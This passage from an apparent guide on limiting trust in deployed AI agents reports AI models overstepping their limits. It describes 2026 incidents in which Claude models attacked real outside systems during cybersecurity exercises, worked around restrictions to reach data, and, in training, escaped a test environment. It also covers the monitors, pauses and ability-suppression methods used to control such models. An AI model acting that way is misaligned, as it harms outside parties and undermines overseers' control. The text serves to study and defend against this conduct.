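| What the company knows | Where to lower trust |
|---|---|
| A tool or record in one workflow was faulty | That workflow |
| An attacker planted text in a shared source | Every workflow that reads the source |
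| The same weights behave this way in other settings | Every workflow that uses those weights |
| Several models from one developer behave this way | Every workflow that uses that developer's models |
| Nobody knows the cause yet | Every workflow where continuing costs more than waiting |

The last row needs a calculation. Suppose reconciliation fails, an investigation will take three days, and there is a 50% chance of a shared cause. Support can lose at most $600 in three days, so the expected cost of continuing is at most $300. Having staff approve its roughly 1,000 runs would cost $2,000, so support can continue. But if a flaw in the billing software could cost $200,000 and a three-day delay would cost $5,000, the company should stop accepting the model's code changes. A tight cap lets a workflow continue while the company is still unsure about the model.

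Anthropic faced this decision several times in 2026. Its September assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One outside partner had built all four exercises, which suggested a fault in the setting, and in July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures.

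Anthropic later revised that diagnosis because it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no sign of concealment, coordination between agents, or goals beyond the assigned exercise.

Two comparisons helped separate the model's effect from that of its circumstances. First, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Second, Anthropic put several models through the same simulated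 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these simulation rates to the real world.

Another tester's results also implicate the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, so the earlier partner's misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. However, both settings were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such severe behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

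Anthropic's early restrictions were similarly narrow. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. Testing resumed once Anthropic had added safeguards, including a monitor that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and explicit statements of scope for outside testers. The company didn't restrict customers using models with safeguards.

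In October, milder problems turned up in a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents, and they had minimal impact. Still, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (also reported in Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

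This was a sensible way to lower trust widely. The problem had appeared in several kinds of work, so the restriction had to be broad. But the cases all involved the same permission, so Anthropic could remove it and let other testing continue. The manufacturer could likewise respond to an unexplained payment by suspending payments in every workflow while still letting runs read records and draft proposals.

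The cause may also lie in training, which can affect several models at once. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, misbehaving more than the company's released models. In a spring review, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. It suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the July incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause. If Anthropic is right, a company that responds to an incident by switching to another model from the same developer may still have part of the problem.

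The manufacturer can't investigate how the model was trained. It can rerun the failed task under the conditions of its other workflows, but it depends on the developer to find deeper causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and deployment conditions produced the worst of them. Until the failure is explained, pausing is a safer default than continuing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's monitoring of its own models alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and triggers an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

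### Switching off abilities inside the model

All the limits so far restrict what the model may do but leave its abilities intact. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) proposes restricting the abilities themselves, through "least-privilege language models". Each request would get only as much of the model's internal computation as it needs, while the stored weights stay the same.

Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. The method replaces selected matrices with a sum of simpler pieces, of which the operator can use the first g:

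W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here Bᵢ is a column of numbers, Aᵢ is a row, and each product BᵢAᵢ is one piece. Lowering g reduces the set of computations the model can perform, and raising g restores the rest. Cutting pieces from an ordinary model ruins it, so the researchers train it further. Each training step uses both all the pieces and a randomly chosen smaller number of them.

The table shows how accurately three small models, with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, answered true-or-false puzzles when they had all the pieces and when they had about 6% of them.

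| Model | Matching brackets | Comparing lengths | Finding a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% → 92% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% → 87% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 97% |

Llama lost almost nothing when the researchers removed 94% of the pieces. The method guarantees that fewer computations are available, but those left may still be enough to do the task someone wanted to prevent.

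More selective cuts look more promising. Rauba and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-0.5B for parts of the network they could reduce to lower accuracy in chosen subjects while keeping it about the same in others. They succeeded for chemistry alone and for chemistry and biology together. The other subjects in the comparison were computer science, mathematics and physics, so the test provides little evidence about side effects on work such as answering customers.

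They also checked whether an ability was gone or only hidden. When they told Pythia-1B not to answer the bracket puzzles, a simple program could still read the correct answers from the model's internal activity. With few enough pieces, the program no longer could. This is encouraging, but the result covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, and a more powerful program might have found more.

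Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that clever prompting or further training may recover suppressed abilities, and that the method alone does not guarantee safety. Someone also has to choose g. One of their schemes starts with a low g and raises it when the model is uncertain. This lowers the average g, but hard requests have to go through the model several times, and the model's own output influences how much of its ability is available. For safety, the manufacturer would do better to fix g for each workflow in advance, which would require access to the weights or a provider that offers such settings.

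Different settings would not make the workflows independent either, because every setting uses the same first pieces. The method could also help least in the code workflow, which has the largest possible loss. A company could try to suppress the ability to write software in support runs, which don't need it, but code runs do. Fixing a billing error takes largely the same skill as hiding a flaw in the fix.
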